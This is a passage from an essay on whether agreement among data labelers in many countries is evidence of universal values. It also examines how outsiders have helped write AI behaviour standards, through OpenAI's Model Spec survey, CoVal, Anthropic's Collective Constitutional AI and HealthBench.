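Moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, add that many moral disputes have causes other than a difference in values. Suppose two labelers disagree about whether a chatbot should urge a woman to report her violent husband to the police. One lives in a city where the police would protect her, and the other lives where they would send her home and tell her husband that she had complained. Both want her to be safe, but their labels differ because the facts differ where they live. Other disputes may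 come from self-interest or prejudice. The disputes that would remain even if everyone were informed and impartial trouble realists most, and philosophers disagree about how many there would be.

Disagreement can still be a reason for doubt. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that you don't know something if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think they are wrong than that you are. A developer who learned that thoughtful people in India and France disagreed about the grandmother might reasonably become less sure of its own answer, but the disagreement wouldn't show that there is no right answer.

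Agreement is just as hard to use as proof. People once argued fiercely about slavery and now mostly don't, which some moral realists take as a sign that moral opinion is moving towards the truth. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that arguments from convergence fail if people's ways of life explain their agreements as well as their disagreements. In that case, people whose lives had become more alike would have come to agree whether or not their shared view was true.

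### How much agreement should change one's mind

The same reasoning applies to the more modest claim that people everywhere hold a value. Agreement supports it only to the extent that agreement would have been less likely if they didn't. In terms of odds:

odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if people share the value / chance of agreement if they don't)

Suppose teams in Kenya, the Philippines and India judge answers to the question about the grandmother. An observer thinks there is a 50% chance that people in those countries share a belief in the right to know. This figure and those that follow are invented.

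If labelers give their own opinions, the teams have a 0.9 chance of agreeing when people share the value and a 0.3 chance when they don't, since the teams can still agree by luck or because labelers are unlike their compatriots. If a rubric tells every labeler that patients have a right to know, the chance of agreement is 0.95 when people share the value and 0.90 when they don't.

| Task | Agreement if people share the value | Agreement if they don't | Probability that they share it, after agreement | Probability after disagreement |
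|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% | 13% |
| Common rubric | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |

Agreement on the open question raises the observer's estimate from 50% to 75%, whereas agreement under the rubric barely changes it. Yet the teams with the rubric agree more often, so their data look more impressive. Detailed guidelines also sharply raised agreement in the British experiment described earlier.

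The figure of 0.90 is too high if labelers often ignore rubrics. If the teams had only a 0.6 chance of agreeing without a shared value, their agreement under the rubric would raise the probability of a shared value to 61%. The argument therefore depends on how closely labelers follow the rubric and how much it covers, and both vary by project.

Researchers who work with labeled data tend to read agreement as information about the instructions. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) treats high agreement as a sign of clear instructions and straightforward material. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) adds that agreement alone doesn't prove that labels are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. If everyone applies a bad definition of harm in the same way, their labels will agree perfectly but still be invalid.

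In the invented example, disagreement under the rubric is more informative than agreement because it is more surprising. It lowers the probability from 50% to 33%, while agreement raises it by about one point. The disagreement might also come from careless work or a badly worded rule, so someone would have to ask the labelers before drawing any conclusion about their values.

### What the InstructGPT tests establish

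The two InstructGPT tests described earlier suggest that labelers' preferences extend beyond one small team. New labelers also preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, and reward models predicted unseen labelers' choices almost as well as those of the labelers they were trained on (69.6% against 72.4%). Ouyang and colleagues infer that their models weren't simply overfitting to the tastes of the people who supplied the training data. That is a fair conclusion, but the tests don't show that people in general share these preferences.

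The comparison with GPT-3 can't show that labelers share universal values, because one answer was often plainly better. In one example, a user asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responds with a list of further story assignments, while InstructGPT writes the story. A Catholic and an atheist would both prefer the story. The original labelers preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and people with quite different moral views could have preferred them about as often.

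The new labelers hadn't taken OpenAI's screening test, so screening can't fully explain their agreement with the original team. But they came from the same vendors, could find and keep online work in English, and presumably followed similar instructions. The result shows that preferences carried over from one group of contractors to another in the same labor market. The same choices from pensioners in Dhaka or farmers in Uruguay, made without any instructions, would have been stronger evidence of universal values.

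The other test used only the existing team, split into five groups. Ouyang and colleagues don't describe a split by country, so each group of about eight people probably had a similar mix of nationalities. If the Filipinos and the Americans had disagreed sharply, both views would have appeared in the training groups and in the held-out group. The reward model could then have predicted the held-out group almost as well as the others, despite the disagreement.

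The test would also have missed a complete reversal of moral views. Suppose the model was as accurate on the 1.1% of prompts that asked for a moral judgement as it was overall. If the held-out labelers had made the opposite choice on those prompts, the model's accuracy on them would have fallen from 72.4% to 27.6%. Its overall accuracy would have fallen by only half a percentage point, less than the published margin of error of 0.9 points.

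Labelers marked 7.7% of the training prompts as asking for opinionated content. If the new labelers had reversed every choice on those prompts, the reward model's accuracy would have fallen by about 3.4 points, somewhat more than the total drop of 2.8 points that Ouyang and colleagues measured. Their result is therefore evidence against complete disagreement on opinions between the groups, but partial disagreement remains possible. They call their study of new labelers preliminary and want more research on broader groups of users and on questions where people disagree.

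### Conditions for informative agreement

Agreement among labelers would be stronger evidence of universal values if they were giving their own judgement. For *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), five people checked translated chatbot answers under the same safety criteria and reached a kappa of 0.82, far above chance. That consistency is useful for measuring safety, but the criteria were fixed in advance and all five people had professional-level English. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that people who speak the tested languages would consider the same answers safe.

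The labelers would also have to reach their judgements independently. In the invented example, agreement on an open question triples the odds. If three separate sets of teams all agreed, the odds would triple three times, and the probability would rise from 50% to 96%. Under the common rubric, it would take about 20 such results to reach even 75%. That calculation still overstates the evidence, because it treats the results as independent when every team is working from the same document.

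Labelers can also lose their independence after they start work. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators settled their disagreements through several rounds of discussion and revised the guidelines as they went. This is a sensible way to make labels consistent, but the resulting agreement doesn't show that each annotator would have made the same decision alone. One persuasive or senior person may have decided for everybody.

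Evidence of universal values has to come from a broad sample as well as a large one, because a value may be common among young graduates in every country and rare among everyone else. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used 550 raters, who chose between actions that did or didn't show a particular trait. Their choices were similar across all the demographic groups the paper recorded, which suggests that the preferences were fairly stable. But most of the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and the paper recommends including a wider range of cultures and places in future experiments. To support a claim about people everywhere, a sample would also have to include people who don't speak English, don't work online and would never pass a labeling test.

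They would also need a wide menu of answers, including one that leaves it to the family to decide what the grandmother hears.

The questions must mean the same thing in each language. Survey researchers call this measurement invariance. A question has it if two people with the same underlying view are equally likely to give the same answer, whichever language or country they answer in. In symbols:

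P(answer | view, country) = P(answer | view)

Once you know a person's view, in other words, her country should tell you nothing more about how she will answer.

Translation can break this condition in ways that are easy to miss. González Barman and colleagues mention kinship terms, which group relatives differently across languages. English has one word for an uncle, while Hindi has separate words for a mother's brother and a father's younger brother. A Hindi translation of a question about whether a young man should ask his uncle for a loan therefore has to specify which uncle. If Hindi speakers then answer differently from English speakers, they may simply have been thinking of a different relative.

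A poor translation can also make labelers appear to agree when they don't. Suppose a rubric asks whether an answer is "harmful". One team's translation uses a word that means "dangerous", and another's uses a word that means "not good for you". The first team thinks an answer could kill someone, and the second thinks it is slightly bad advice. Both mark it as harmful, so their labels match even though they disagree about how bad the answer is.

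Researchers can check for this by asking several questions about the same attitude. If people in two countries who give the same answers to the other questions consistently differ on one of them, that question probably doesn't work the same way in both countries. Researchers can also compare labels with a trustworthy measure of the same thing, such as long interviews. But *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) finds that people who build datasets rarely establish what their labels measure, which makes such comparisons nearly impossible. It cites a 2020 study in which a third of the datasets had no labeling guidelines. Without guidelines, an outsider can't tell whether the labelers agreed because of their own views or because someone told them what to say.

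The survey of 15,000 people in five countries described earlier meets more of these conditions than any publicly known commercial project. But it found a similar spread of opinion in each country, not a value that everyone held.

### What diverse labelers can show under a rubric

A developer may want labelers from many countries for reasons unrelated to universal values. If it plans to enforce one policy against threats in Kenya, Brazil and Poland, it needs to know whether people in those countries can apply it the same way, and agreement among labelers is the right evidence for that.

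Labelers who disagree can show a developer where its guidelines are unclear. In the mental health project, agreement fell to 39% in the round when a new annotator joined. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may have misread the guidelines, or noticed something the others had learned to ignore. Either way, the guidelines hadn't made the boundary clear enough for someone who wasn't there when the others worked it out. A team that never recruited anyone new might not have discovered this.

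Government AI institutes ran into similar problems when they tested two chatbots in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from countries including Singapore, Japan, France and Kenya tested the models' handling of requests involving crime, privacy and other risks. Singapore's institute wrote the annotation guide, and people at the participating institutes marked each answer as acceptable or not, and as a refusal or not. The labels were used to evaluate finished models rather than train them, but the annotators were in much the same position as labelers with a developer's rubric.

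They soon found answers that didn't fit the categories. In Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay and some other languages, a model might begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions. Some answers were gibberish, which couldn't usefully be called safe or dangerous. After discussing such cases, the institutes added a "not applicable" category. Vij and colleagues recommend clearer guidance for ambiguous cases and allowing several labels for one answer.

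People who know a language can also notice things that the author of a rubric would miss. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct "no", which Vij and colleagues attribute to politeness. Someone reading a literal English translation might not recognise such an answer as a refusal. The institutes also found literal translations of the test prompts inadequate, partly because some kept English names or referred to Japanese media figures. These observations need confirmation, since most languages had only a few annotators and little cross-checking.

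Some omissions concern what counts as harm. González Barman and colleagues reproduce the list of protected classes from OpenAI's instruction sheet for InstructGPT. The list includes veteran status, genetic information and citizenship, but not caste. If a labeler from Chennai points this out, the developer can fix the instructions for everyone, but her objection may never reach the developer if the labeling form has no space for it.

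Labelers can contribute this kind of knowledge without any control over the standard. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) traced what each institute did in three joint tests. Kenya's institute moved from annotating answers to designing tasks, and in a later test of AI agents its researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Adan and colleagues call this content authority and distinguish it from framework authority, the power to decide what counts as harm and how to score it. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the agent test. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Singapore again supplied annotation guides, although the institutes asked annotators for fuller observations because of what they had learned the previous time.

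### The pluralist case for diverse evaluators

González Barman and colleagues would say that looking for agreement misses the main benefit of diversity. They argue that people in different social positions notice different things, and that comparing their views exposes mistakes each group would miss on its own. They give the example of primatology, where researchers long explained hierarchies mainly by what males did, and the bias became apparent only when more women entered the field and also paid attention to the females.

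This argument doesn't depend on premise 5. It can succeed even if no value is universal, because a single labeler who spots the missing caste category improves the rubric, even if nobody else agrees with her at first. Labelers don't have to represent their countries either, as long as they see something that others don't and have some way of passing it on.

The primatologists could propose a rival explanation, publish it and argue with their colleagues. A labeler who ranks two answers alone, and whose reasons nobody records, can't do any of this. González Barman and colleagues themselves stress that developers require evaluators to comply with guidelines. One example of potentially harmful text in OpenAI's instruction sheet is a sentence saying that Stalin had good reason to think his enemies were plotting against him. A labeler whose grandparents died in a Soviet camp and one who admires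 Stalin would both have to mark it as potentially harmful, so hiring both would make the team more diverse without changing the label.

González Barman and colleagues want someone to check whether evaluators follow the instructions, but they admit that it can be hard to tell a mistake from a value that the instructions didn't anticipate. A supervisor who corrects every departure from the guidelines will remove some of the perspectives that the diverse team was supposed to add, while one who corrects none will also let careless and malicious labels through.

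They recognize most of this, so they ask for much more than a list of nationalities. They suggest letting evaluators write their own answers, or asking some to judge openly as conservatives and others as liberals, so that nobody has to pretend to be neutral. They also want evaluators with different views to discuss and revise their ratings together. These changes would let labelers' differences affect the data, and the make-up of the group could then matter a great deal.

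González Barman and colleagues would still keep racist and sexist values from guiding the instructions given to evaluators, and they propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point for deciding which values are legitimate. They describe it as a minimum consensus that many countries accept at least in law, but a government's legal acceptance doesn't show that the people in that country hold the same values. Someone also has to decide how the Declaration applies to a chatbot's answer about a dying grandmother. As long as evaluators must follow the instructions, diversity matters most among the people who write them, so González Barman and colleagues want them written by a panel with many different perspectives.

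## Shared authorship: when people in many countries help write the standard

Labelers who apply someone else's rubric contribute little to its content, but people outside the company can also help write it. Those who do become part of the normative source, the people whose standard determines which label is correct. Their values can get into the data even if every labeler follows the rubric exactly.

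A good test of whether participants helped write a standard is whether the text would have been different if the developer had asked other people, or nobody. The number of participants is a worse test because it doesn't show how much they wrote. Someone who approves of a finished policy agrees with the standard but hasn't helped write it.

### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people on how chatbots should answer contentious questions. It followed pilot studies of similar size that OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) had announced. The participants lived in 19 countries and originally came from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, the United Kingdom, India, Kenya and Japan. They all had to read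 English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 invented prompts, ranked four answers to each, and gave reasons. They did not edit or review the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI selected the prompts, whereas PRISM's participants chose what to talk about.

To compare people's rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model read the document and rank the same answers. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

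The 80% agreement is weaker evidence of support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, and says this probably affects how the model interprets the rules. The model may therefore have agreed with participants partly because of that training. OpenAI could check this by giving the model different rules or none. If agreement stayed near 80%, the written rules would explain little of the agreement.

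OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes to the document. In one, a researcher read people's preferences and suggested new wording. In the other, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and tested which changes would bring the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this.

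OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally against its safety policy, planned product changes and risks that don't show up in a single conversation. It adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

According to *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by the news site LLMBase, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content on any topic for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also favored more tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI kept its restrictions on tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and put off any change on erotica until it had done more research.

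OpenAI had a plausible reason to overrule participants on political content. A person who reads one message tailored to one voter can't easily judge the effect of ten million of them. But on this account, participants got an existing rule clarified, and OpenAI decided whether to change anything more basic.

OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals about the higher-ranking rules in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users and developers can't override some rules, while others are defaults that they can change. Anyone at OpenAI can propose an amendment, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one of several inputs. The Model Spec commits OpenAI to the principle that "humanity should be in control" of how AI behavior is shaped, but people outside the company have no vote on the document.

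### Criteria written by participants

The participants in OpenAI's survey also wrote criteria for good answers, and Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these as a dataset in *CoVal*. For each prompt, people rated six ready-made criteria on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The researchers used language models to find entries that were unclear, irrelevant or too subjective, then removed them. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained.

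Some of these criteria contradict each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice.

Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For the Senegal question, it kept the criteria for a neutral tone, cited evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but dropped the Islamic context. They acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. A minority's view can therefore disappear while people are writing the rubric, before any labeler or reward model is involved. A Senegalese villager who reads only French could not have taken part.

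The full collection gives individuals more influence, because of how it weights each criterion:

weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

Participants couldn't see one another's suggestions, so only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it. If she gave it a 10, its weight is 10 × 1 = 10. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. One person with a strong opinion can therefore count as much as 16 people with moderate ones. This weighting protects both minority views and eccentric ones.

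In a follow-up study, 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. In both groups, people preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, only somewhat more than the 50% expected from guessing. The criteria therefore reflect something other people also want.

The people who write a criterion don't control how others apply it. Another prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of the four criteria required the response to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones. One GPT-5 model urged kindness and respect and left a blank for the parent to fill in with the family's own belief. It never affirmed that the relationships were equally legitimate, but the published scores list the criterion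 as met.

Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosing model behavior, and they don't report using it to train a released model. So far, the participants have helped write a test of how models behave, which could influence future models if OpenAI acts on the results.

### Anthropic's American constitution

Participants had more control over the text in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), but they were all American. A roughly representative sample of about 1,000 adults used the online platform Polis to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic removed duplicate and irrelevant proposals, then rewrote the remaining ones that had broad support as principles a model could apply.

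About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's existing constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well in tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this project to the constitution for Claude 3, released in 2024.

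This is the clearest case of outsiders changing a developer's standard for a released model. The principles would still have come from Americans and Anthropic's editors even if labelers in Kenya, India and the Philippines had applied them. Anthropic says the method could work with broader groups or particular communities. An international version would be a better test of shared authorship across cultures.

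### HealthBench and its physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests how well models respond in 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI gave control over the detailed criteria to 262 outside physicians, who had practised in 60 countries between them. They wrote criteria for individual conversations, such as whether an answer tells the user to seek emergency care, and gave each a positive or negative number of points. A language model then checks which criteria an answer meets.

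These physicians wrote criteria that largely determine the score, rather than only applying a rubric, but OpenAI chose the physicians, the themes and the overall design. HealthBench is a test, so it affects a model's behavior only if a developer uses the results or the criteria to change the model.

Criteria written by doctors from many countries can still favor the medical practices of some regions. Fred Mutisya, Shikoh Gitau and colleagues argued in 2025 that HealthBench relies more on expert opinion than on strong clinical evidence, and so risks turning regional habits into a standard. They pointed to thin coverage of neglected tropical diseases and to mismatches with guidelines in some regions, especially in Africa. They proposed basing the criteria on published clinical guidelines instead.

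Suppose a mother in western Kenya writes that her son has had a fever since yesterday. A criterion that rewards recommending rest and fluids may suit a child in London, but in a malaria region the answer should recommend a malaria test. A doctor who has practised in Kenya might write a better criterion from experience. Basing the criterion on a national guideline would make the advice depend less on which doctor wrote it, and would shift some of the authorship from the doctor to the health ministry.

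### A panel that writes and monitors the instructions

González Barman and colleagues want to give outsiders continuing authority over the instructions. They want a varied panel to decide the principles behind the instructions because a group of engineers in Silicon Valley can try to imagine other people's perspectives, but can only consider what occurs to them.

The panel would also monitor how labelers apply the rules. If a labeler kept departing from them, the panel would decide why, and could then add a rule, clarify one or provide an example. In the InstructGPT project, OpenAI's researchers had the power both to monitor labelers and to revise the rules. A panel with those powers would set the norms behind most of the labels.

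González Barman and colleagues suggest first choosing panel members by age, gender, religion, education and nationality, then adding criteria as experience and complaints show who is missing. They expect a more varied panel to need more mediation, because some members will have more power than others. They draw on existing ethics panels and similar advisory bodies for methods.

Human rights would limit what the panel could decide. It could choose how frankly a chatbot should talk about death, but could not tell labelers to prefer racist answers. The proposal has developers set up the panels but leaves open what happens if a developer rejects a panel's decision. If the developer can simply overrule it, the panel is an advisory body, though one better informed about the unclear cases.

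### Rubrics for particular places

People in different places could have different rubrics instead of writing one together. Okolo and Tano (2024), in *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market*, recommend adapting labeling guidelines to the norms and values of the regions where data workers work. They also want these workers to help create and refine the guidelines. They give the example of workers who must label people's race using American categories that make little sense where the workers live.

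A developer can follow one of these recommendations without the other. An American developer that reads about Kenyan customs and writes a special rubric for Kenya still sets the norms itself, whereas Kenyan labelers would set them if they wrote the rubric and decided its unclear cases.

A rubric for judging advice should usually fit the place where users will use the chatbot. A team in Nairobi may be judging answers for users in Texas. A rubric based on the team's local norms would then apply Kenyan values to Texans, which is no better justified than applying Texan values to Kenyans. Local labelers could still help a great deal when the users live in the same place.

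Developers also have to keep the rubrics separate during training. If they pool comparisons from several places without recording which rubric applied, the reward model will average out the differences between the rubrics. They would need either a separate reward model for each rubric or a single model whose input specifies which rubric applies to each conversation.

### Objections and replies

In all the completed projects, the developer kept control of the questions, the editing or both. Public input may therefore mostly support decisions the company would have made anyway. OpenAI, for example, chose the prompts, which determined what participants could object to, and its staff decided which objections to accept.

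Somebody still has to edit thousands of suggestions, and some participants in CoVal wrote only "Yes" or "+1". Hitzig and colleagues released the longer set of criteria alongside the short one, so outsiders can check much of the editing and try another method. Participants can also help choose the questions. A speech on the website of PDIS, a Taiwanese government office for digital innovation, describes an earlier project with OpenAI in which 1,000 Americans helped set the agenda for an online deliberation. These measures reduce the developer's control over the process, but the developer is still free to ignore the result. Publishing a reason for every rejected proposal and asking participants to check the final wording would at least make that harder to do quietly.

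Participants may also be unrepresentative. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a survey of 1,000 people chosen in proportion to population would include about 40 people living there. OpenAI's survey included about 330. The other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each. If half of 37 people supported a proposal, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points in either direction even for a random sample of their country, and these participants were not randomly sampled.

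González Barman and colleagues reply that a panel representative of the world is hardly feasible, and ask whether representation should be the main goal. If the aim is to find what a rubric has missed, one person who notices the absence of caste may be enough. They suggest experimenting with groups in which marginalized people are slightly overrepresented, to see how much the model changes. This is a good reply if the panel's job is to find mistakes, but it doesn't help a developer who claims that the public has approved its rules, because that claim depends on how many people agree and how the developer chose them.

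A fair and representative process can still produce a rubric that harms a minority. In a country that punishes same-sex relationships, most people might want a chatbot to tell a gay teenager that he is sinful. A panel of typical citizens could write a local rubric that requires that answer. The teenager belongs to that country as much as the majority does, so the developer can't decide whose values to follow just by respecting local values.

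The human-rights limit is meant to prevent this, but someone has to interpret it. The Universal Declaration's article on discrimination names race, sex and religion but not sexual orientation, which would have to come under "other status". González Barman and colleagues accept that the Declaration's interpretation is controversial, but say there seems to be no less controversial starting point. A developer could also let local panels add protections to a common minimum but not remove any. That would work well for caste discrimination in India, but less well if a panel protected a religion from insult in a way that stopped people who had left it from explaining why.

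Local rubrics also lack the advantages of a single standard. A common rubric lets a developer compare safety across countries and lets users know what to expect wherever they are. With local ones, the same question about contraception could get a full answer in one country and a refusal in another. The Bangladeshi nurse in Manila from the earlier example might reasonably want Bangladesh's standard, the Philippines' standard, or neither.

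OpenAI's Model Spec distinguishes fixed rules from defaults, which suggests a compromise. A developer could keep one set of fixed rules everywhere and let local groups write some of the defaults, such as how directly to discuss a terminal illness. OpenAI says future work could define several sets of defaults that reflect different perspectives and values. Users could then choose between them, which would suit the nurse. But a user's choice is a poor way to settle questions that affect somebody else. A man who wants to read his wife's messages shouldn't be able to get help by selecting the defaults of a place where husbands expect to do so.

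The table compares these cases and proposals with ordinary labeling:

| Case | Where the participants live | Can they change the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling under a fixed rubric | Often in many countries | Only by filling gaps or persuading the developer to change the rubric |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey | 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States | They influence proposals, and OpenAI decides |
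| CoVal | The same 19 countries | They write criteria for comparing models, and researchers edit them |
| Collective Constitutional AI | United States | They propose principles and vote on them, and Anthropic edits them |
| HealthBench | Physicians who have practised in 60 countries | They write the criteria for a test that OpenAI designed |
| Pluralistic panel (proposal) | Many countries, if nationality guides the selection | Yes, including the unclear cases, unless the developer can overrule them |
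| Local rubrics (proposal) | The place that each rubric covers | Yes, if local people write the rubric themselves |
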